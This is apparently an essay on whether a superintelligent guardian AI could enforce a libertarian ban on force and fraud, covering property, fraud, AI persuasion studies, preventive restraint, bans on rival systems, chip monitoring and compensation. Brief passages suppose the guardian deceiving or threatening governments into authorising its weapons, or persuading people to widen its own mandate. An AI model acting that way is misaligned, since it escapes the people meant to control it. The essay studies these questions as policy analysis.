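A mathematical proof about software can cover every case that meets its assumptions, including untested ones. Such proofs have usually taken years of expert work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. AI systems that write proofs could greatly reduce that work. Such proofs could make a guardian's software much harder to attack.

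Proofs about the guardian's software would not show that the guardian followed its mandate, because a proof covers only the property that engineers specify. For example, a proof might show that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Engineers can define a memory error exactly, by listing which parts of memory a program may use, but nobody has an equally exact definition of aggression.

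Suppose a guardian's trained neural network gives every situation a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be an attack. A short program then orders the guardian to disarm the people involved whenever the score is above 0.9. Engineers could prove that the program never gives this order at 0.9 or below, and that the computer calculates each score exactly as the network's weights require. Both proofs would still be correct if the network gave a peaceful protest a score of 0.95 and the guardian disarmed the police protecting it.

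To ensure that the guardian never confused a peaceful protest with an attack, engineers would need a mathematical description that distinguished the two in everything its sensors might record. They would then have to prove that the network's scores always matched this description. They would also have to assume that the sensors worked and that nobody was feeding them false information.

Proofs could be more useful for limiting what a guardian can do. For example, engineers might prove that the software controlling its weapons accepts an order only if at least five of seven governments have signed it. The guardian would then depend on people again, whatever its network computed. But the proof would not cover new weapons the guardian built, or stop it from deceiving or threatening governments into signing. Any three of the seven governments could also start a war together and refuse to sign,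 which would prevent the guardian from using those weapons against them.

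## Whether force and fraud can be defined for a machine

Engineers couldn't define force or fraud as exactly as they define a memory error without a list of what each person may do and own, and the instruction "prevent force and fraud" doesn't include that list.

### Who owns the field

In *Six Reasons Libertarians Should Reject the Non-Aggression Principle*, the philosopher Matt Zwolinski (2013) gives the example of A, who is crossing a deserted field when B leaps out from hiding and hits him with a club. Libertarians allow owners to defend their property, so if B owns the field and A had no permission to cross it, A is the aggressor, even if B used too much force in response. Otherwise, B appears to be the aggressor. A guardian watching through a camera would see the same thing in both cases, so it could not tell whom to stop unless it knew who owned the field.

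Zwolinski concludes that "aggression", as libertarians use the word, means violating property rights rather than using violence. Explaining rights as protections against aggression is then circular.

Libertarians can reply that rights come first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nozick's rights exist before any government or contract, and people use them to judge both. Designers could therefore write down the rights and define aggression as violating them, which would break the circle. But they would then have to make all the difficult decisions when listing the rights. In *Defending the Non-Aggression Principle*, a reply to Zwolinski, George H. Smith quotes Rothbard's definition of invasive action as violence, theft or fraud that takes away someone's freedom or property. A machine can't recognise theft without information about who owned the thing. Another reply, on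 Mises Wire, concedes that the non-aggression principle does not specify what property rights people have.

Two guardians with the same instruction but different land registers would take opposite sides in a dispute over a field. The definition of force depends on how someone comes to own a field justly, which is itself disputed.

### Smoke, squatters and threats

Smoke from a neighbour's chimney enters my house and my lungs without my permission. Zwolinski notes that Rothbard counted industrial pollution as aggression, and argues that by the same reasoning driving, smoking and lighting a fire at home are aggression too. A guardian that strictly enforced a ban on aggression would have to stop all of them.

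Nozick would have allowed pollution when its benefits exceed its costs, provided the people it harms are compensated. Suppose a power station's smoke costs each of 100,000 neighbours 1 a year, while its customers gain 500,000. Both the strict rule and Nozick's are meant to protect people's rights, but the strict rule requires every neighbour's consent, so a guardian enforcing it would have to close the station if one person refused. A guardian enforcing Nozick's rule would let the station keep running as long as it paid the neighbours 100,000 in total.

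Zwolinski (2014), in *Libertarianism and Pollution*, examines attempts by Nozick, Rothbard and Mack to avoid a total ban on pollution. He finds none entirely successful, though all three seem to aim at a principle of "live and let live". *Pollution and Minimizing Aggression* points out that banning pollution also imposes costs, and proposes a compromise that minimizes total aggression. A guardian with that goal would be the kind of enforcer Nozick rejected, since it could wrong one person to spare others.

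The Mises Wire reply more practically suggests letting convention decide where a concept such as aggression applies. Most societies do this already, tolerating barbecues but not lead smelters in residential streets. But conventions differ between countries and change over time, so a worldwide guardian would need to know whose to follow and when to update them.

One reader of *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* asked whether squatting is violence. Squatters who move into an empty house touch nobody, and the first person to use force may be the bailiff who removes them. In many countries, squatters who openly occupy land for long enough, often ten years or more, can become its legal owners. Whether an eviction defends property or attacks it could therefore depend on its date, even if everyone behaves in the same way.

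A machine also needs the list of rights to tell which threats count as force. A robber who demands money at gunpoint may never touch his victim, but libertarians count this as force because he threatens to do something he has no right to do. A baker who refuses to hand over bread without payment also makes a threat, but only to keep what is his.

Even with the list, blackmail is a hard case. The blackmailer threatens to publish a true secret, which he may be entitled to do, and asks for money, which anyone is allowed to do. Rothbard concluded that blackmail should be legal. Nozick would have limited what the blackmailer could charge. Governments often make similar threats. Suppose a country threatens to stop selling gas to its neighbour unless the neighbour leaves an alliance. A guardian that followed Rothbard would do nothing, while one that followed Neyman's rule against extortion might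 intervene.

### Whether libertarians can ban fraud

Fraud uses no violence. In a passage that Caplan discussed on Econlib (2009), the writer Will Wilkinson said that the "or" in "force or fraud" seems to imply that fraud isn't force. He asked why the phrase shouldn't also include other questionable ways to get people to do things.

The philosopher James Child (1994) developed this doubt in detail in *Can Libertarianism Sustain a Fraud Standard?* Libertarians start from two rights, to control oneself and to control one's property, and hold that others may not interfere with either by force, threats of force or theft by stealth. Child argues that fraud involves none of these.

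Child's example is Jack, a competent adult who swaps his cow for beans that two con men say are magic. A robber would bypass Jack's judgement by overpowering him, and a thief by coming at night. The con men make Jack an offer, and he has every chance to think about it and be sceptical. They lie to influence his decision, but he still makes it. Libertarians also hold that competent adults are responsible for their own bargains. Child concludes that Jack has no right to get his cow back.

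Child knew of no libertarian who accepted this conclusion. A short piece from the Cato Institute comes close. It argues that a libertarian government would not make fraud a crime and would reduce it only by enforcing contracts. Buyers could then insist on a written promise that the seller's claims were true. Child admits that this reply might defeat his argument, but doubts that it works. If Jack is responsible for believing a false description, he seems equally responsible for believing a false promise, so it is unclear why the state may enforce the promise.

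Child also argues that libertarians who simply added a ban on fraud would have trouble explaining why the state should not ban other lies. If the state may punish lies about beans, it would seem to have more reason to punish lies in politics, which can do more harm. Sellers also lie when buyers ask for their lowest price, and few people want the police to get involved in that.

Benjamin Ferguson (2018), in *Can Libertarians Get Away with Fraud?*, agrees with Child that deceit violates no libertarian right. He also thinks a contract cannot fix the problem, because a seller can lie about a clause promising honesty, and about any further clause meant to guarantee it. But he thinks Child overlooked the difference between a forbidden exchange, such as buying a neighbour, and an invalid one, such as buying a neighbour's boat when something went wrong in how the parties agreed to the sale. Ferguson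 argues that deceit is still wrong by ordinary moral standards and that consent obtained by wrongdoing is invalid, so con men who get a cow by deceit hold it unjustly.

This reply would get Jack his cow back in principle, but Ferguson accepts that it means an exchange can be unjust even when it violates no libertarian right. Ordinary morality might also condemn taking advantage of someone's desperate need, which would make many hard bargains invalid too. A guardian that used his solution would need a theory of ordinary morality, and a narrow mandate was meant to avoid giving it one.

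Rothbard called fraud implicit theft, because the victim agreed to hand over property only on a condition that the other side did not meet. If Jack agrees to trade his cow for magic beans and the con men give him ordinary ones, they have not met his condition. This account is more convincing than treating the trade as Jack's own mistake, but it requires a way to tell which of the victim's beliefs count as conditions of the trade.

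Ferguson's test is whether the buyer would have agreed to the same terms if she had known the truth. Suppose a seller who would accept 800 for a car says he can't go below 1,000, and the buyer pays 1,000. She would have offered less if she had known the truth, so ordinary haggling is fraud under this test.

### Persuasion that is neither force nor fraud

AI systems can now change people's minds better than expert human persuaders can, at least in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

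The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than the control chat did, and the AI moved it another 4.6 points. Coaching against the AI narrowed the gap to 4.1 points. In a later experiment, professional canvassers raised donations to Save the Children by about 7p per person out of a £1 bonus, while the AI raised them by about 21p.

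The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When limited to human speed and length, the AI did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did. People were hardly more likely to feel deceived when more of the claims were false.

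When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, compared hidden and open persuasion. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation. The hidden arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

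A ban on deception would therefore have allowed the method that worked while prohibiting the one that barely did. Child distinguishes three standards for sellers that can also be applied to persuasion. The most permissive allows any lie, the weak fraud standard bans false statements about important facts, and the strong one also bans misleading hints and deliberate omissions.

| Conduct | Any lie allowed | Weak fraud standard | Strong fraud standard |
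|---|---|---|---|
| Saying that ordinary beans are magic | Allowed | Banned | Banned |
| Hiding a car's known fault | Allowed | Allowed | Banned |
| A chatbot hiding its aim of changing the user's mind | Allowed | Allowed, if its claims are true | Banned, if the aim counts as an important fact |
| Openly making true claims faster than people can check them | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The last row describes truthful but overpowering persuasion, which is neither force nor fraud in the usual sense, though someone might call it force because it bypasses people's judgement. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which offers reasons that people can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. In a 14-minute conversation, that leaves about 23 seconds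 for each claim, including the time to read and reply, so people could reject the claims but could not inspect many of them.

An AI can make more claims than its audience can check, but so can a good lecturer, and a guardian that treated this as force would be policing speech. A limit on how fast and how much an AI may write would be easier to define and enforce. But it would be a new rule rather than an interpretation of "force" or "fraud", and an AI that wrote no faster than a quick human speaker talks could still address millions of people at once.

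The need for such a rule is uncertain. Velez and colleagues point out that chatbots cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation, and Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence of comparable effects outside studies. Governments might still use AI propaganda against one another. A reader of the night-watchman post worried about this, and thought distinguishing legitimate from illegitimate influence would be more ambiguous than the watchman's other tasks.

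If the guardian's mandate banned only force and fraud, it could still try to persuade people, by honest argument, to widen that mandate. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, 48 per cent of people who initially opposed a proposal supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the various groups of humans. Governments with time to deliberate and their own AI advisers should be harder to persuade, but a superintelligence would be more persuasive than the systems in the study.

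### Police across a disputed border

Another reader of the post asked what the night watchman should do if China sent police officers to Taiwan to arrest people. Beijing claims Taiwan but has never governed it. The United Nations recognises Beijing's government as China's only representative, and its secretariat treats Taiwan as a Chinese province. Taiwan has its own elected government, police and army.

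If the mandate defines aggression as sending armed officers into another government's territory without its consent, the designers still have to say whose territory it is. They could follow United Nations practice, which gives some weight to law, or actual control, which is easier to observe. Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014, and the UN General Assembly still regards it as Ukrainian. Sending armed officers into Crimea would therefore be aggression by Russia if the guardian followed the UN, but aggression by Ukraine if it followed actual control.

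| Event | Territory follows UN practice | Territory follows actual control |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese police land in Taiwan to make arrests | Let them in, and stop Taiwanese police from resisting | Stop the Chinese police |
| Ukrainian police enter Crimea to make arrests | Let them in, and stop Russian police from resisting | Stop the Ukrainian police |

Many people would want control to decide the case of Taiwan and legal title to decide the case of Crimea. They could justify the difference by saying that Taiwan's people elect their government, while Russia took Crimea by force. But the definition would then include a theory of how governments acquire the right to rule, which goes far beyond a ban on crossing borders.

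Neyman's watchman acts only against large-scale aggression, so it might ignore China sending twenty police officers to Taiwan. Governments would have a reason to stay just below any threshold. If the limit were 1,000 officers a week, China could send 900 a week and have 46,800 in Taiwan after a year. The watchman could limit the total instead, but someone would have to decide the period over which to count it.

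The major powers could write a special clause for Taiwan, as Neyman suggests, but they would then have to agree in advance on the order the guardian would give. The present peace depends partly on their not having to agree. Since 1979, the United States has acknowledged Beijing's position that Taiwan is part of China without endorsing it. A guardian cannot leave the question open in this way, because it has to either stop the police officers or let them pass.

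### What human courts and imperfect enforcement supply

Human law also contains vague words, but courts make it workable. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but judges have to decide whether it covers bicycles or toy cars. They consider the rule's purpose and earlier cases, and each decision guides later ones.

Officials and juries can also decline to apply a law whose meaning is clear. In eighteenth-century England, stealing goods worth 40 shillings from a house was punishable by death. Juries often valued stolen goods at 39 shillings to save a thief's life, even when the goods were plainly worth more.

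Some breaches of property rights succeed because nobody stops them in time. In February 1960, four black students sat down at the whites-only lunch counter of a Woolworth's in Greensboro, North Carolina, and stayed after the staff refused to serve them. Many others joined them in the following days, and the shop began serving black customers at the counter that July. Under strict property rights, people who refuse to leave a private shop are trespassing. A guardian that removed every trespasser at once would have ended the protest before it could change anyone's mind.

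Governments tolerate some breaches too. After Uganda invaded Tanzania in 1978, Tanzania's army drove the invaders out and then overthrew Idi Amin, whose government had killed at least tens of thousands of Ugandans. Most other governments tolerated the overthrow. A guardian that protected every border would have stopped Uganda's invasion, but it would also have stopped the Tanzanian army at the border and left Amin in power, unless its mandate included stopping his killings.

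Perfect enforcement also changes the effect of a rule whose authors expected people to break it. Suppose a driver speeds 200 times a year, is caught once and pays a fine of 100. If cameras caught every offence, the driver would pay 20,000 under the same law. Designers therefore could not copy existing laws or treaties unchanged into a guardian's mandate. They would have to decide which breaches had been tolerated willingly, and some of those breaches are useful only because nobody authorised them in advance.

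Lax enforcement also has victims. Police can ignore crimes by their friends, and powerful countries get away with invasions that would ruin a weak country if it attempted them. A guardian that stopped every breach would end this favouritism. There is little reason to tolerate any nuclear attacks or engineered plagues. The case for tolerance is much stronger where the rule itself may be wrong.

### A guardian that interprets like a judge

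The reader who raised the case of Taiwan predicted that a night watchman would fail because nobody can describe international politics in simple rules without loopholes, and expected attempts to align AI to fail for a similar reason. But applying a concept doesn't require an exact definition. Judges can agree on many cases of aggression without being able to define it exactly, and AI systems learn to use words from examples rather than definitions. A superintelligence could study every precedent, recognize that 900 officers a week amounted to an invasion, and treat similar cases alike.

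A superintelligent guardian would handle vague wording much better than a fixed list of rules would. It would have more trouble with Taiwan, where the governments disagree about who has the right to rule, not about the meaning of a word. A judge usually settles such a dispute by applying law that somebody else made, but where the governments accept no shared law on the question, the guardian would be making law by deciding.

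The guardian would then have a judge's power without the limits on a human judge. Higher courts can overturn a judge's ruling, legislatures can change the law, and judges depend on officials to carry out their rulings. International judges have even less power to enforce their decisions. In 2016, a tribunal in The Hague rejected most of China's claims in the South China Sea, and China refused to accept the ruling. The guardian could enforce its own rulings immediately, even against a government with good reason to think them wrong.

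Neyman suggests that a separate panel settle unclear cases, which would divide this power if the guardian obeyed the panel. But the panel might need weeks to decide about police officers who would land within hours, and the guardian would have to do something in the meantime.

Designers could instead tell the guardian to act only when something is aggression under every reasonable definition. It would stop a nuclear attack on a city but leave Taiwan to deal with the police officers itself. The guardian would have much less room to make law, but it would protect fewer people. The rule would also reward aggressors for inventing a legal claim. Iraq declared Kuwait an Iraqi province soon after invading it in 1990. Almost every other government rejected the claim, and a guardian would need the judgement to reject it too.

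## Whether a guardian may act before any wrong is done

Even a guardian that could recognise every act of aggression would often have to act before any aggression had happened. A minimal state mostly responds afterwards. Its police may stop an attack in progress, but its courts punish burglars and swindlers after the fact and make them compensate their victims. This works because the burglar can still pay and the victim is still there to be compensated. After an engineered plague, there might be no offender able to pay and no victim left to compensate, and the threat of punishment doesn't deter people who are willing to die in the plague they release.

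Nozick thought a state needs some power to prevent wrongs. His dominant association stops people from punishing its clients by unreliable methods, and he pointed out that any legal system that bans private justice relies on the same kind of prevention. But he allowed much less prevention than a guardian would need, and his limits are hardest to reconcile with the ban on rival superintelligences, the power a guardian needs most.

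### One seizure to prevent five killings

Suppose a gang is about to kill five people and the guardian cannot reach the gang in time. The gang's leader has a sister who knows nothing about the plan. If the guardian seizes her and threatens to hold her for a year, the leader will call off the killings. Seizing her would violate one person's rights but prevent five much worse violations.

A guardian built on the "utilitarianism of rights" that Nozick rejected would add up the violations under each option and choose the option with the smaller total. If a wrongful seizure counts as 1 and a killing as 100, the total is 1 if it seizes the sister and 500 if it leaves her alone and the five are killed, so it must seize her. A guardian with side constraints may not seize her, whatever the totals. It can still warn the five, guard them or use force against the gang, because Nozick lets people pursue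 a goal by any means that violates no constraint.

Nozick's reason is that people lead separate lives. When a person accepts pain at the dentist's to avoid worse pain later, that same person benefits. But the seizure would harm the sister and benefit five other people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many readers still find the constraint paradoxical because they assume that killing is wrong for its bad results, and that the bad results of several killings add up to something worse than the results of one. Nozick rejects that way of adding. He thinks each person's standing as an end in themselves limits what anyone may do to them.

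Engineers might try to imitate a side constraint by giving the guardian a large penalty for its own violations. Suppose the penalty is 1,000 for each wrongful seizure it commits and still 100 for each killing by someone else. It will refuse to seize the sister to prevent five killings, which total 500, but it will seize her to prevent eleven, which total 1,100. In any test with fewer than ten lives at stake, it would behave exactly like a guardian with a real side constraint.

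In a footnote, Nozick considered giving infinite weight to an agent's own violations of rights, but dismissed this as a gimmick. It would also paralyse a machine guardian, because almost anything it did would carry some small chance of violating somebody's rights, and any chance of an infinite loss outweighs every finite gain. A guardian with side constraints therefore needs a rule about how much risk of violating a right it may take.

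### Catastrophic moral horror

In another footnote, Nozick asks whether side constraints are absolute, or whether people may violate them to avoid "catastrophic moral horror". He says he hopes largely to avoid the question. A theory of ordinary policing can leave it open, because police rarely face such cases. But preventing catastrophes is a guardian's main job, so the exception could cover most of what it does.

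Designers might let the guardian override a constraint when at least a million lives are at stake. If it counts expected deaths, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a billion deaths meets that threshold, and a faint suspicion about a laboratory could justify seizing its director's family.

Nozick's argument is weakest when the threat is extinction. If the gang had a weapon that would kill everyone, including the sister, seizing her would benefit her as well as others. She could object that nobody had asked her, but Nozick conceded that his argument against sacrificing one person for another needs further steps to rule out using force on people for their own good. Designers could therefore defend an exception for threats that would also kill the person whose rights the guardian violates, provided the evidence is strong. An exception for any threat that would kill many people is harder to reconcile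 with his view.

Most prevention wouldn't need an exception, because stopping people who endanger others does not sacrifice an innocent person. Some dangerous people are innocent, though. Nozick imagines that someone throws a man down a well at you. The man will survive by landing on you but will crush you, and Nozick asks whether you may destroy him with a ray gun first. A careful scientist whose virus is escaping through a fault in the building is in much the same position as the man. There are also innocent shields, such as hospital patients whose equipment depends on a data centre that attackers are using. Nozick thought that anyone who makes non-aggression central has to resolve such cases, but he left them unresolved.

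### A thousand laboratories

Imagine a thousand laboratories whose research each carries a 0.1 per cent chance of releasing a catastrophic pathogen. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent.

Closing one laboratory lowers the overall risk by less than 0.04 percentage points. Every director can truthfully say that their own laboratory is 99.9 per cent safe and that closing it would make almost no difference.

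Theories of natural rights hold that stealing even a penny violates someone's rights, so they can't simply ignore small harms. But if every small chance of harm also violated rights, nobody could drive a car. Nozick found no principled place to draw the line, and described three ways to treat a risky activity:

1. Forbid it.
2. Allow it if those who carry it out compensate anyone they actually harm.
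3. Allow it if they compensate everyone they expose to the risk.

Compensating victims afterwards is useless in a pandemic that kills most people. Compensating everyone in advance is possible in principle, but if eight billion people each asked for 10 dollars, a laboratory would need 80 billion dollars before it opened, so in practice it could not operate.

Nozick was uneasy about forbidding people from doing things because they couldn't pay for the damage they might cause, since so many ordinary activities put others at risk. He discussed a suggestion by the legal scholar Charles Fried that people would agree to let one another impose normal risks, because each gains the freedom to impose them too. This agreement would explain why a driver needn't pay every pedestrian. It does much less to justify a laboratory that could kill billions, because hardly anyone else imposes a risk like that.

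Nozick also thought it too strict to ban a whole group of activities when some could continue safely. A guardian could reduce the total risk to about 1 per cent by leaving only ten laboratories open, or by making all thousand a hundred times safer. Somebody would have to set the 1 per cent limit, and perhaps choose which ten laboratories stay open. Nozick wrote that a state of nature has no central body entitled to make such choices.

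His discussion of preventive restraint suggests a way to choose which laboratories close. When only the total danger matters, the people who create it can compete for payments to stop. The guardian could hold an auction and pay the 990 laboratories that asked for the least. Their owners would then be closing by agreement, and those who valued their work most would tend to continue. But the payments would also give people a reason to open laboratories.

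### Ten million sites

The guardian may not know which laboratories are dangerous. Suppose it screens ten million laboratories, workshops and server rooms, of which ten are preparing a catastrophe. Its test catches all ten but also gives a false alarm at 0.1 per cent of the harmless sites:

9,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000 harmless sites.

Suppose 10,010 sites are flagged and only ten of them, about one in a thousand, are dangerous. If each dangerous site would kill a million people, a guardian that minimised violations would seize all 10,010 unless it had a gentler way to find the ten.

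A flagged site has about the same chance of causing a disaster as each of the thousand laboratories, but the two cases differ morally because every laboratory put people at risk, while the 10,000 harmless sites put nobody at risk. For those sites, the 0.1 per cent measures only the guardian's ignorance of which sites are harmless. Nozick raised this problem about epileptics who are forbidden to drive. Nobody can tell in advance which of them would be harmless drivers, but he asked why a harmless one should "bear the full burden of our inability".

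The guardian should therefore inspect sites before seizing them. A second test with the same false-alarm rate would leave only about ten harmless sites under suspicion, if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. But they might be related, since a vaccine factory that looks like a weapons plant from above may also buy the same equipment as one. Compensating the owners would be cheap. If each inspection closed a site for a week and cost its owner 50,000 dollars, paying all 10,000 owners would cost 500 million dollars, or about 6 cents for each person on Earth.

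Restraint burdens people more than an inspection burdens a factory. Nozick used "preventive restraint" for any restriction meant to reduce the chance that someone will violate rights, including curfews, weekly reports to an official and gun control. Its extreme form is locking people up because they seem likely to commit a crime. He thought the public could compensate these detainees only by building a pleasant guarded area with resort hotels, and could be sure it was pleasant enough only if other people tried to get in. He used this example to show what defenders of preventive detention would have to pay for. He concluded that there was "little, if any, scope" for legitimate preventive restraint.

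### Growing stronger and preparing to attack

Nozick objected to preventive restraint partly because of its cost. He also thought that people may not restrain someone for a wrong that depends on a decision that person has not yet made.

Nozick approached this question by asking when a country may strike first. It may attack a neighbour that is about to invade, or one that has announced it will invade once it is ready. On the usual view, it may not attack a neighbour merely because the neighbour is growing stronger and might invade one day. Nozick argued that this difference does not depend on how likely the invasion is, though many people would say it does. He imagined one neighbour that will use a new device next week, with some chance of conquering the country, and another that is building up its army and is exactly as likely to invade within ten years. The country may destroy the device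 but may not attack the growing army. Nozick thought a 2.5 per cent chance of the damage of war would justify self-defence if the neighbour had already set the process going.

The device can do harm without any further decision, whereas the army harms nobody unless its government later decides to use it wrongly. Nozick therefore proposed that nobody may forbid an act that would do harm only after a further major decision to do wrong, unless the act is a planned step towards that wrong. Under this principle, Neyman's watchman could destroy Russia's weapons once Russia was preparing to invade Poland, but not merely because Russia was building more tanks. It could stop a terrorist who bought a DNA synthesiser to make a plague, but not a careful student who bought the same machine.

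The obvious objection is that a stronger rival may be impossible to stop by the time it decides to attack. Nozick recognised this but still thought others should not interfere, even though waiting would leave them weaker. He said he did not need to supply the theory behind his principle. The principle is plausible for armies, because a country that waits can usually rearm or find allies. But a country that let a hostile government build the first superintelligence might never get another chance to defend itself.

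### A wrong, a risk or competition

Whether the guardian may forbid a rival superintelligence depends on the kind of rival. Nozick's distinction between outlaw, risky and well-behaved protective agencies also applies to superintelligences.

| The rival | Example | What the guardian may do | What it owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong | A government trains a system to conquer its neighbours | Stop it | Nothing |
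| A risk | A company can't show that its system will stay under control | Stop it if the risk is high enough | Compensation for any disadvantage |
| Competition | A peaceful country builds a system as safe as the guardian | Leave it alone | Compensation for any wrongful interference |

Whether a rival AI is a risk or just competition depends largely on alignment. A system that its makers cannot control resembles the device in Nozick's example, because once they switch it on, it can cause harm without any further decision by them. A system that reliably obeys a peaceful government is more like an army. The case for banning rivals therefore weakens as people get better at aligning AI.

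The watchman in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* would stop others from building comparably powerful systems that are not aligned to it. This is awkward because the paper assumes that people have more or less solved alignment, so such a system might be perfectly aligned to somebody else, which is not a wrong on Nozick's view.

Nozick's principle fits a ban better when nobody knows how to align a superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose such a ban on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They note that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 per cent, four times the risk that Nozick thought would justify self-defence. But this estimate is a rough opinion about AI progress in general, and any single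 project may carry less risk. Their treaty would forbid everyone, including the governments that enforce it, from building a superintelligence until it was safe. A guardian's ban would exempt the guardian and might last as long as the guardian did.

Defenders of the guardian could reply that even a safe rival adds to the total danger. If the guardian has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong, an equally safe rival raises the chance that at least one of them does to about 2 per cent. But the same calculation would justify shutting down the guardian and keeping the rival. A rival might also be able to stop a guardian that went wrong.

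Neyman's alternative of auditing rivals instead of banning them is easier to defend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that monitoring may be the only way for an association to learn that another agency is well behaved. But on Nozick's view, the guardian would have to leave alone any rival that passed. Neyman's audit would be stricter, checking that the rival would do nothing the guardian wanted to prevent. If becoming strong enough to resist the guardian was one of those things, no real competitor could pass.

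### Looking for rivals

A guardian might make far fewer false accusations when looking for rival superintelligences than when looking for pathogens. Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary of *AI 2040: Plan A*, say that about 99 per cent of AI-relevant computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare. If there were a thousand such centres, a guardian with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent would wrongly flag about one.

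Hidden chips are the harder problem. *Introducing Plan A* describes audits that would let the United States be confident that at least 98.5 per cent of China's chips were at known sites. If China had ten million chips, up to 150,000 could still be hidden. Scher and colleagues stress that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share. They would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of sixteen Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about 500,000 dollars in total in 2025.

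Better algorithms would make the search harder. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and leave those below 10²² unmonitored. They cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and could then be trained unmonitored. Inspectors would eventually have to search home computers. To prevent this, the treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms.

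Nozick's principle gives little support for restricting what researchers publish. He gives the example of someone who publishes the plans of banks' alarm systems. Publication is harmless unless a reader decides to rob a bank, so the principle as he first stated it would protect the publisher. By the same reasoning, a guardian could stop people from running a dangerous algorithm but not from describing it. That power would be of little use if anyone could run the algorithm at home. Readers of the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A argued about the same problem, and one wanted penalties for any sharing of advances in AI. Someone replying on behalf of the plan objected that such limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI and the evidence that a system is safe.

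### What the guardian would owe to those it excluded

If the guardian forbade a risky rival, Nozick's principle of compensation would require it to make up for any disadvantage the ban caused, but not for every lost opportunity. Suppose a country would have had an income of 100 with its own superintelligence, the ban leaves it with 50, and a country in a normal position has 60. The guardian would owe it 10, the amount needed to bring it up to the normal position.

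| Standard | What the guardian pays |
|---|---|
| Compensation for disadvantage | 10, to bring the country up to 60 |
| Full compensation | 50, to bring it up to 100 |
| Market compensation | Usually more than 50, whatever the country could have bargained for |

Under Nozick's principle, a company that could still sell ordinary AI systems at a profit would receive no compensation. A researcher with no other way to earn a living would have a better claim to it.

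What counts as a normal position would change over time. While nobody has a superintelligence, a country is not disadvantaged by lacking one. But if the guardian's makers used superintelligent systems to run their hospitals, factories and armies, a country without such systems would be in the same position as Nozick's epileptic. The guardian would then owe that country access to similar services, as well as protection from countries that had the systems.

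Recent treaty proposals offer some of this. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests that sharing AI resources and technology could persuade states behind the frontier to join. It also describes a proposed international organisation that would certify states. Certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Scher and colleagues suggest offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and imposing economic sanctions if stronger pressure is needed.

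Plan A relies more on letting several countries continue to develop AI. Axios reports that companies in different countries would move slowly towards superintelligence under a verified agreement. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the agreement would begin with the United States and China and eventually include every country that controls a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain. Each country would regulate its own companies, so it would need less compensation for exclusion. A country with neither AI companies nor chip factories would have much less to bargain with.

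An offer meant to win a country's signature differs from Nozick's compensation because its size depends on how much trouble the country could cause by refusing, while compensation depends on how badly off the ban leaves the country. A poor country with no AI programme might have the strongest claim to compensation but get the smallest offer. Treaties also reward countries that sign and pressure those that do not, whereas Nozick's independents have a claim to compensation even though they never agreed to anything. On his principles, anyone may refuse to trade with a country that stays out, but a government may not stop its own citizens from trading with that country.

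Neyman's watchman would instead improve itself so that it could safely allow excluded countries stronger systems. That would reduce their losses in medicine and industry, but their systems would always be weaker than the watchman. They would lose their best chance of defending themselves against it, and the watchman could not make up for this by promising to protect them from itself.

Nozick briefly considered a community too poor to compensate the dangerous people it restrains. He would still let it restrain them, but only if everyone else gave up enough to be about as badly off as the people restrained. Under the same rule, a guardian's makers would have to be as defenceless against it as the countries they excluded. They could not keep a secret way to control it, or any power to change its mandate that those countries lacked.

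## Whose property a guardian would protect

A guardian that compensated everyone it restrained would still protect what people already owned. A ban on theft covers both a billionaire's shares and a tenant's bicycle, but it is worth much more to the billionaire. Whether that is fair depends on how people came to own what they have and on what others can still do to change who owns what.

### Nozick's theory of just holdings

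Nozick's entitlement theory gives three ways to become entitled to something:

1. Just acquisition, which means taking something that nobody owns by a permissible method.
2. Just transfer, such as a gift or sale from someone who was entitled to it.
3. Rectification, which restores what someone lost through an injustice.

Nozick held that a distribution is just if everyone is entitled to what they hold, however unequal the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why he thought it mattered how people came to hold what they have. Three people might have incomes of 12, 10 and 9, or of 4, 22 and 13. The first distribution is more equal and the second has the larger total, but neither fact settles which is just if the person with 4 is the slave of the person with 22.

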